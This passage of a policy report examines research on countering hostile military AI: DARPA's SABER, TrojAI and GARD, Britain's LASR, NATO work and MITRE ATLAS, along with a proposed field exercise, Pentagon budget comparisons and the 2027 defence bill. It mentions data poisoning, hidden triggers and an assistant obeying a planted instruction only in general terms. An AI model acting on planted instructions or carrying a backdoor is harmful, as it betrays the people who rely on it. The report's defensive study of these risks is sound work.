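where *P* is the system's performance under attack as a share of normal, *T* and *C* are the time and cost of producing the attack on a common scale, and the weights *a*, *b* and *c* add up to 1. The goal is to raise *R* by 40% over nine months. The team could manage that without doing any more damage. With equal weights, suppose *P* starts at 0.8, *T* at 0.6 and *C* at 0.7. If *T* falls to 0.3, *C* falls to 0.4 and *P* doesn't change, *R* rises from 1.43 to 2.0, which is 40%. Cheaper attacks are a real danger, but a commander will want to see *P* separately. For the drone, Bastian's slides also pair the mission's success rate with its failure rate,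 which would make a more damaging attack lower the team's score. The intended figure is presumably the success rate under attack.

Public contracts give some idea of SABER's size. BAE Systems received $3.9 million (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*, 2026), and the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract that May. GovContractFinder's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) lists a $4.7 million award, apparently a third contract. Together they total about $12.6 million. Because Kitware's contract runs for two years, full results are unlikely before 2028.

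Britain announced its Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) in November 2024 with £8.2 million of government money (LASR, 2024). Plexal, an innovation company that is part of LASR, lists the defence ministry's laboratory Dstl, the intelligence agency GCHQ, Oxford and Queen's University Belfast among the partners. LASR's *Mitigating AI Security Risks to Support National Security and Economic Growth* states that the laboratory's purpose is to strengthen defence and national security while supporting commercial advantage. In March 2026 LASR invited proposals on the security of AI supply chains, which is as relevant to banks as to armies.

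NATO's work is harder to follow because its research groups publish little about work in progress. A list from the Turkish Ministry of National Defence includes a 2024–2027 group on defending machine learning against attack. In October 2025, NATO held a symposium in Virginia on the security of military AI, and the NATO S&T Journal has invited some of the speakers to submit longer papers for a special issue.

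NATO has been considering how to share information about AI for some time. *Deep Machine Learning for Cyber Defense* reports that an earlier NATO research group discussed how member states could share methods, models and data. In 2023 another NATO team, led by the American research organisation MITRE, made better exchange of threat information an early priority. Technology executives had told the team's leader that they couldn't phone a competitor about a flaw that probably affected both companies (DefenseScoop's *NATO taps MITRE to lead AI adoption and assurance 'exploratory teams'*). MITRE also runs ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI and ways to reduce their effects, which companies including CrowdStrike, Fujitsu and JPMorganChase helped to expand (MITRE, 2026). Such a catalogue is useful for sharing known methods, but armies won't use it to list their own unrepaired weaknesses.

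### Programmes set against the questions

| Question | Programmes with visible work | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| For comparison: attacks on a single model in the laboratory | GARD, TrojAI | Well covered, except for the newest models |
| What can an opponent's AI do? | None of these; think tanks study procurement and wreckage | Not visibly covered |
| How much does AI add to an opponent's strength? | None; SABER excludes AI-assisted hacking and jamming | Not visibly covered |
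| Do results carry over to the field? | GARD's photographs, SABER | Partly covered |
| Was it an attack or a fault? | TrojAI, on natural trojans | Partly covered |
| How does expecting deception change trust? | None | Not visibly covered |
| How do opposing AI systems interact? | None; the *Singapore Consensus* covers civilian agents | Not visibly covered |
| How long does recovery take? | US Army laboratory work on vehicles under cyberattack | Partly covered |
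| What can allies share safely? | NATO groups, ATLAS | Partly covered |

A question described as "not visibly covered" may still be the subject of classified work, which nobody outside government can see. Intelligence agencies must be assessing Chinese and Russian AI, and SABER has a classified part. But secret results don't help most university researchers, suppliers or smaller allies, and outsiders can't check them.

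Researchers have best covered the subject they can study with a computer and a public dataset, and the gaps are mostly in questions that take soldiers, an opponent or both to study. Two plans could narrow these gaps. Sofia and colleagues want their proposed robustness benchmark ready by 2029 and trials with real operators by 2030. In the United States, DARPA (2026) is setting up AI Forge with the National Science Foundation and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. AI Forge will bring together universities, leading AI companies and security agencies to help set research priorities.

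### An exercise with and without AI on the other side

One feasible study would measure how much AI helps an opponent find allied troops. A company hides and moves 20 vehicles in a training area for six hours. An opposing force searches for them in two runs, with the same number of drones and staff in each. In one run, it uses image-recognition software and a program that combines sightings into tracks. In the other, its staff watch the video and mark the map by hand. The opposing force gets equal training time with both methods and may change its tactics during a run, but not its software.

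Each company would face both versions, on different but similar ground. Half would face the AI first, because companies will hide better the second time. Two opposing-force crews would alternate for the same reason. Nobody would tell the companies which version they were facing. Satellite trackers on the vehicles would let umpires score the reports without knowing which version had produced them.

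The main measure is the share of vehicles the opposing force locates accurately enough, and soon enough, to strike. Umpires would also record:

- the time from first sighting to a proposed strike;
- the number of proposed strikes on decoys or empty ground;
- how many vehicles the company had to leave idle in order to stay hidden.

The last figure matters because a company that hides so well that it can't do its job has also lost something.

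Suppose the organisers want to detect a rise of 15 percentage points, such as from 35% of vehicles found to 50%. The number of companies they need is roughly

*n* = 7.84 × *s*² / *d*²

where *d* is the difference to detect and *s* is the standard deviation of the difference between a company's two runs. The 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. If *s* is 20 points, the formula gives 14, and a correction for the small sample raises this to 16. The study therefore needs 16 companies and 32 runs. If each company faced only one version, it would need about 58 runs, assuming that results from single runs also vary by 20 points and that a company's two results are moderately correlated.

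The assumed value of *s*, 20 points, may be wrong, so the organisers should try four companies first. If *s* is 30, they will need about 34 companies. With two training areas and one run a day in each, 32 runs take 16 days, plus setup time. Armies do hold exercises larger than this, though it is a large one.

A small difference would also be informative. With 16 companies, the margin of error is about 11 points either way. If the AI found only 2 points more than the human analysts, the study would rule out a 15-point advantage for that software on that kind of terrain. The result would be weak evidence about next year's software, so the organisers should keep the videos and run new models on them. Those tests would be cheap, but they couldn't show how the troops would have reacted to a better opponent.

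The organisers should mostly avoid adding forged orders, jamming and warnings about deception. Warning half of the companies would leave eight in each group, enough to reliably detect only a difference of about 30 points or more. A separate desk experiment with a few hundred operators would answer the question about trust better and at lower cost.

### Who could do the work

| Group | What it has | What it lacks |
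|---|---|---|
| Universities | Experts in statistics, psychology and machine learning; freedom to publish | Military sensors and software, realistic enemy equipment, often security clearances |
| Defence laboratories | Test ranges, troops, captured equipment, secret data | The newest AI models and specialists; freedom to publish |
| AI companies | The strongest models, computing power, records of misuse | Battlefield data, and independence when they test their own products |
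| Ukraine's forces | Combat data, Russian drones, operators with experience of deception | Time, spare staff, and conditions they can control |

Universities could start the trust experiments and the simulations of opposing systems now, since neither needs secret equipment. At least some of the trust experiments would still need real operators, because students may not react as an air defence crew would. Defence laboratories are best placed to run the exercise. A university team could design it and decide in advance how to analyse the results, which would make it harder for a ministry to publish only the parts it liked.

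AI companies have records of how intruders use their models, but releasing them could expose customers or teach other attackers. The companies could instead analyze the records to answer researchers' questions and return totals, much as TrojAI's testers returned scores. Kunertova wants NATO to adopt a code of conduct for its dealings with technology companies, including rules for civilian software engineers in war zones. Research near a front would also need those rules.

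Data from Ukraine are the most valuable and the hardest to interpret. Ukrainian forces use their best equipment where the fighting is worst, so a new camouflage net could appear to increase losses. Limited randomisation would help. If a brigade has new nets for only half of its gun positions, it could pair similar positions and toss a coin to decide which of each pair gets one. No position would be worse protected than before, and after some weeks the brigade could compare strikes on positions with and without the new nets. Commanders would need the right to overrule the coin toss, and allies would have to supply record-keepers because the brigade has no one to spare.

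An organization also has to hold the results that no single country or company wants to publish. Waltzman and Szayna suggested building on the emergency response teams that deal with computer attacks. The first team started within weeks of the Morris worm, which spread across the internet in November 1988. More teams followed, but they weren't coordinating internationally when a second worm spread a year later, so in 1990 they formed a global forum. A similar body for military AI could take confidential reports, remove the details that identify a system, and warn every ally that uses the same model.

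## Is the area under-studied?

The claim that too few people study how to counter hostile AI depends on four premises:

- Little money and few papers go to countering hostile AI compared with building AI.
- The need is large.
- Nobody is already doing the work in secret or under another name.
- More research would help.

The claim fails if any of its four premises is false. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance of being true, and treats them as independent, should give the whole argument only a 41% chance of holding. A reader can therefore easily find every step plausible and still be too confident in the conclusion.

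### What the budgets show

In 2019 Jason Matheny, then head of CSET and a former director of IARPA, said that less than 1% of AI research and development funding was going to AI security (C4ISRNet, 2019). He compared the situation with ordinary computing, where organisations were still adding protections against weaknesses that dated from the 1980s. His figure is a seven-year-old round estimate, and it covers the protection of AI systems, not defence against drones or forged orders.

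The Pentagon doesn't publish a single total for spending on countering hostile AI, so anyone comparing it with current spending on building military AI has to estimate the ratio from figures that measure other things. The figures for building are clearer, at least for drones and other uncrewed systems. The 2026 budget request was the first with a separate section for autonomy, at $13.4 billion, according to DefenseScoop's *Billions for new uncrewed systems and drone-killing tech*. For 2027 the Pentagon asked for $53.6 billion for autonomy, drones and supporting logistics, DefenseScoop (2026) reported in April.

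The Pentagon's $54.6 billion request for autonomy is about four times the previous year's, but a much-quoted comparison gives a far larger increase. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reported that funding for a single office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, would rise from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose, a military news site, that the new request combines all uncrewed efforts, including procurement, training and maintenance. Much of the money would also buy airframes, batteries and spare parts, so the total overstates spending on AI.

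Estimates of funding for countering AI depend on what they include. DARPA's SABER programme, which tests attacks on military AI outdoors, has public contracts worth about $12.6 million over two years. The Pentagon's counter-drone task force requested $580.3 million in research funding for 2027, up from $6.5 million, according to the drone news site DroneXL (2026). MeriTalk, which covers government technology, reports a total counter-drone request of $20.6 billion and a cyber request of $20.5 billion.

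| What counts as countering hostile AI | Amount per year | For every $1,000 requested for drones and autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| SABER's public contracts | About $6.3 million | 12 cents |
| The counter-drone task force's research request | $580.3 million | $11 |
| All counter-drone requests | $20.6 billion | $384 |
| Counter-drone and cyber requests | $41.1 billion | $767 |

The share ranges from about 0.01% to more than 75%. The lowest figure leaves out every other security programme, including secret ones. The highest includes interceptors that the armed forces would need even if humans piloted every enemy drone, and network defences against intruders who do not use AI.

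The headline total of $75 billion may also count $14.4 billion twice. MeriTalk reports that the $53.6 billion includes $39.2 billion for autonomous systems, and that $14.4 billion of the counter-drone money belongs to the same initiative. Those sums add up to exactly $53.6 billion, which suggests that the $53.6 billion already includes the $14.4 billion. If so, the Pentagon requested about $60 billion in all, and the counter-drone and cyber requests together slightly exceed the $39.2 billion for building autonomous systems.

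These are also only requests. Most of the autonomy money depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets budget bills pass the Senate by simple majority, according to Breaking Defense (2026). If that bill fails, the ratio will change without any increase in AI security spending. The Senate Appropriations Committee, in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, objected to relying on "one-time infusions of cash" and recommended more regular funding, including for drones and counter-drone technology. Steady funding matters even more for research, because a laboratory can't hire a team for five years with money that may not be renewed.

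Publications are no easier to count. A search for "adversarial" finds thousands of papers on generative adversarial networks, a way of producing images by training two models against each other, which usually have nothing to do with military adversaries. A paper on a field trial of camouflage nets against self-steering drones may not mention AI in its title. Even an accurate count would give a paper on a student's small improvement to an image attack the same weight as one reporting a year of trials with soldiers.

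The premise that this area gets little money and few papers therefore holds if the area means only testing military AI against a determined opponent, which receives little identifiable money. It is doubtful if the area also includes stopping drones and intruders, some of which use AI, because a great deal of money goes to that work.

### How large the need is

The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, reported that the US intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment of March 2026 described China as the most capable competitor in AI and noted that AI had already influenced targeting in recent wars. The assessment is a reason to take the threat seriously, but it doesn't show that any particular countermeasure needs more research.

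The evidence is strongest for drones and intrusions. Russian drones without a radio link have killed people, and intruders using AI have stolen designs from drone makers. There is no comparably clear public case in which poisoned training data or a printed pattern changed the result of a battle. An army would overspend on some attacks if it divided its research budget evenly among all those in the academic literature.

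The need for research can still be large before an opponent has done much harm, if the armed forces are about to buy a lot of equipment that will be hard to alter. The 2027 request suggests that the United States is about to do so. Matheny's comparison with old computer systems applies well to weapons. If a navy installs a recognition model in 50 ships and then finds a weakness in how the model connects to the radar, it may have to change all 50, whereas finding the weakness in a prototype would mean changing only one.

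The need for research also depends on what militaries already know how to do. Nobody has to prove that a warship should have offline backups or that a headquarters should confirm an order to surrender. If a military hasn't done these things, the problem is mainly money, training or discipline.

### Secret work and other names

Much of the work relevant to countering hostile AI exists under other names, and it covers most of what a defender would use. Academic research on attacks against machine-learning models is extensive. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini keeps a public list of thousands of papers on adversarial examples, the altered inputs used in evasion. Electronic warfare has had its own units, laboratories and test ranges for decades, and armies have practised deception for far longer.

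However, these fields leave gaps between them. Academic researchers often alter the pixels of a fixed image, electronic warfare specialists study the signal, and deception planners usually focus on an enemy commander. A real attack could use a decoy, jam the sensor that would expose it, and lead a decision-support system to recommend the wrong strike. Specialists could understand each part well without anyone knowing how often the whole attack would work. SABER is one attempt to study such combinations.

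Secrecy makes the remaining gap hard to measure, because governments don't announce which of an opponent's models they can fool. DroneXL notes that the Pentagon won't even disclose exactly how many drones it fielded under Replicator, its earlier programme to buy thousands of cheap ones. A defence official may therefore know that a question still open in the public literature has already been answered.

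Public silence is weak evidence about whether a government has a large secret programme on fooling enemy AI. Suppose someone starts by thinking there is a 50% chance that the programme exists. If it does, there might be a 70% chance that it stays out of public view. If it doesn't, there might be a 5% chance of a misleading rumour, and so a 95% chance of silence. Hearing nothing then lowers the probability of a programme only to about 42%. Britain kept radar chaff secret for more than a year, which is a good reason not to lower it much further.

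Congress has also ordered some of the missing work. The 2026 defence act requires the National Security Agency's AI Security Center to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft and sabotage by other states, according to Lawfare, a website on national security law. It also requires a new steering committee of senior defence officials to assess where opponents' AI is heading. If the committee does this well, it will answer part of the question of what an opponent's AI can do, although the public may never see the answer.

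Researchers are already studying most of the separate parts of this problem. Tests that combine those parts are more likely to be neglected, as are questions about people, such as how operators behave once they expect deception. Those experiments don't need secret equipment, so secrecy is a poor explanation for why they are scarce.

### Whether more research would help

More research of the same kind would probably help little. Developing another method for hiding a car from a public image recogniser doesn't show whether an army's own system works in fog against an opponent who moves the decoys every night.

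Field studies look more valuable because they can change what armies buy. A rough test of whether a study is worth its cost is

*p* × *M* × *g* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the study changes a decision, *M* the money that moves as a result, *g* the extra value per dollar in its new use, and *c* the cost of the study. Suppose a $10 million trial might persuade the Pentagon to move 1% of its $20.6 billion counter-drone request to something that works half as well again. The gain would be 1% × $20.6 billion × 0.5, or $103 million. The trial would pay for itself if it had about a 10% chance of causing the change.

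The weakest part of this calculation is *p*, the chance that research changes a purchase. A ministry may have already signed its contracts, or a trial may be too small to give a clear answer. Researchers can raise *p* by agreeing with the buyers beforehand which result would change the purchase. If no result would, the money is better spent on equipment.

Researchers also lack some things that money can't buy. A university with an extra $5 million still can't buy a week of a brigade's time or a PLA targeting system. Some of the most useful help, such as letting outside researchers add measurements to an exercise the army is already holding, would cost a ministry relatively little.

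The public record contains too few realistic tests of how AI, deception, jamming and people affect one another in combat, but it doesn't support the usual, broader claim that defence against drones, intrusions or altered images is neglected as a whole.

### Why the gap might exist

If the area is under-studied, Pentagon policy is the most obvious possible cause. On 9 January, the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Pentagon, issued a strategy headed "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". In it, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", according to Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*. "Alignment" usually means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend. Hegseth also told commanders to treat adoption rates and the length of each development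 cycle as decisive.

An office that reports its adoption rate every month has little reason to look for a flaw that would lower it. But Matheny described the gap more than six years before the strategy, so the strategy can't have caused it and could at most widen it. The faster purchases the strategy encourages also make good testing more urgent.

A better explanation for the long-standing part of the gap is that successful protection is often invisible. If engineers remove a hidden trigger before anyone uses it, no commander can show that the fix saved a battle. Counter-drone spending fits this explanation. Drones leave wreckage and casualties on video, and the task force's research request rose almost ninetyfold in a year. This is only one case, and the earlier budget was bound to be small because the task force was new. Even so, the request contrasts sharply with the sums for testing AI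 models.

Responsibility for the problem is also scattered. A House subcommittee's May 2026 draft, published in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, would require the Pentagon to review how five offices and commands share cybersecurity work and to name one official accountable for its networks. None of the five has the general job of countering an opponent's AI. Leah Siskind of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies described AI threats to The Cipher Brief as "a whole portfolio" that includes influence operations, stolen models and military uses, and argued that a coherent strategy has to deal with them all at once.

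Splitting responsibility among several offices doesn't always lead to neglect, because they may each fund research that a single office would have cut. The split does more harm to tests that need every office to take part. For example, the cyber command can supply hackers and the army can supply decoys, but each may reasonably expect someone else to pay for the exercise.

Lack of access is a serious obstacle for work on China. Carlos Perez, of the security company TrustedSec, told The Cipher Brief that outsiders have limited visibility into the models China doesn't release, so the gap with American models could be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest. But lack of access explains only part of the problem. Access to Russian systems is much better, because researchers can examine those that crash in Ukraine. Public research on Russian drones does seem to be ahead of research on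 Chinese decision-support systems in its coverage of hardware, but it still lacks reliable success rates.

Academic reluctance has some precedent. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, the Pentagon's effort to use machine learning on drone video, and Google did not renew the contract. But the employees objected to helping the US military find targets, and a researcher with the same objection might be happy to protect a hospital's network or study how soldiers detect forged orders. Universities have also joined British and American programmes on AI security.

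Some barriers come from governments. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the negotiated text of the defence bill, would extend limits on funding for basic research with certain academic institutions. The House subcommittee also wants a report on tighter screening of researchers' foreign ties. These measures may prevent theft, but they make it harder to assemble a team in a field where many specialists have studied or worked abroad.

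Related subjects have also drawn attention. Black and colleagues observed in 2024 that much research had dealt with tactical questions or non-military topics such as AI safety, and they tried to examine strategy in their own study. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly had added a provision on human authority over lethal force to the Senate's 2027 defence bill. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* called in October for safety, ethical and legal protections in the same bill.

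Both proposals concern what American forces may do with AI, not what an opponent does with it. That doesn't show that one subject takes resources from the other. Rules that require thorough testing of autonomous weapons could even produce useful data on deception, if the testers include it. But a ministry might treat a policy on human control as also being a defence against an enemy who has no such policy.

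### When better AI is the best defence

Some people think the way to counter an opponent's AI is to have better AI and use it sooner. In *The best way to counter bad artificial intelligence is using good AI* (Makridis, 2024), a former chief operating officer of the CIA makes this case for biological threats. He cites an IARPA programme that produced AI that can tell genetically engineered organisms from natural ones. AI suits this task because there are far too many genetic sequences for people to compare by hand.

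The military version of the argument puts more weight on speed. Openly available Chinese models were three to seven months behind the best American ones by the estimates The Cipher Brief gave in 2026, while armed forces take years to absorb new technology. Let *g* be the gap between the two countries' models in months, and let *a* and *b* be the months that the allied and opposing armies need to put a model into service. The allies get there first only if

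*a* < *g* + *b*

If the opponent's models are three months behind the allies' and it needs 18 months to field them while the allies need 24, the opponent is ready three months earlier. Cutting the allied time to 18 months would instead put the allies three months ahead. Widening the gap between the models to nine months would do the same, but would probably be much harder.

This is a strong argument for buying software faster but a less convincing one against studying countermeasures, because it is based on the assumption that a system is ready once it enters service, whether or not it works under attack. Aaron Estes of the security company Binary Defense, who stressed speed of deployment in the same article, also said military AI has to cope with deception, manipulation and poor communications.

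Better AI is the best defence when it does the defensive job directly and the defender can act on the result. A stronger model can help a software company find and repair flaws before attackers do, or help an air defence unit's interceptors follow a faster drone. In both cases, a slow and thoroughly tested system may lose to a fast one that makes a few more mistakes.

The argument fails when the opponent is trying to mislead the defender's AI. If three allies rush to install the same recogniser, they will all have the same flaw. A more capable assistant with access to more files can also do more damage when it follows a planted instruction. Some defences, such as digital signatures on orders, don't depend on having better AI.

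Speed and research on countermeasures can also support each other. An army that can replace a model in days recovers faster from an attack, but only if it can quickly tell that the old model has failed.

### What the 2027 defence bill would do

On the evening of 8 December 2026, the US defence bill for 2027 still needed votes in both chambers and the president's signature to become law. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) and its House counterpart had released the negotiated text that day. It draws on a bill that the Senate committee approved in June and one that the House passed on 22 July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026).

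Smith (2026) reported in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* that the House Rules Committee planned to take up the bill on 9 December, while the Senate wanted to combine it with other legislation, including a stopgap to keep the government funded. The bill would authorise $1.15 trillion but not provide the money, which Congress supplies through separate appropriations. It also leaves out the $350 billion the administration hopes to get through reconciliation, so passing the bill would not secure most of the autonomy request.

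The negotiated text includes a trial of software that automatically checks the security of data in AI systems. Such software typically looks for sensitive data that too many people can reach, so it could make poisoning and theft harder. Other sections cover protecting weapons from hacking and setting standards for networked, autonomous weapons that shoot down small drones. All three would help against hostile AI, but none is a general plan for countering it.

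The earlier drafts contained more ambitious proposals, which the negotiators were free to change or drop. The House subcommittee's draft would set up a Pentagon-wide programme for reporting AI failures and weaknesses, with protection for people who report in good faith. The Pentagon would have to send Congress an unclassified summary every year from 2027 to 2031, which could provide some of the figures that outsiders now lack. But the draft defines an incident by its effects, such as a serious loss of performance, and doesn't require investigators to establish whether an opponent caused it. Adding that requirement would make the reports much more useful for studying attacks.

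The same draft would aim to put new AI models on the Pentagon's general-purpose AI platforms within 30 days of their public release and include adversarial testing in the process. The value of that testing would depend on how much of the 30 days testers get. In its June summary, the Senate Armed Services Committee described plans for security standards for AI agents and a central record of AI incidents. It also wanted a study of whether using AI weakens essential military skills, which would help show whether troops could still do their work if an attack disabled their software.

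Lawmakers' requests for reports also indicate their priorities. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, judged the House especially favourable to industry and innovation, and the subcommittee's requests fit that description. In its chapter on cyber matters, the subcommittee asked the Pentagon for 11 reports and briefings. Five are about adopting AI or autonomous software, four about cybersecurity, and two about cloud computing and communications with Taiwan. Some would help with resilience, including one on AI that keeps working without a network connection. None is about how the Pentagon plans to counter an opponent's AI.

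The subcommittee did make that kind of request about biotechnology. It asked for a briefing by March 2027 on how foreign adversaries might use the technology against the United States, where American defences fall short, and what strategy would counter the threat. It could ask the same three questions about AI.
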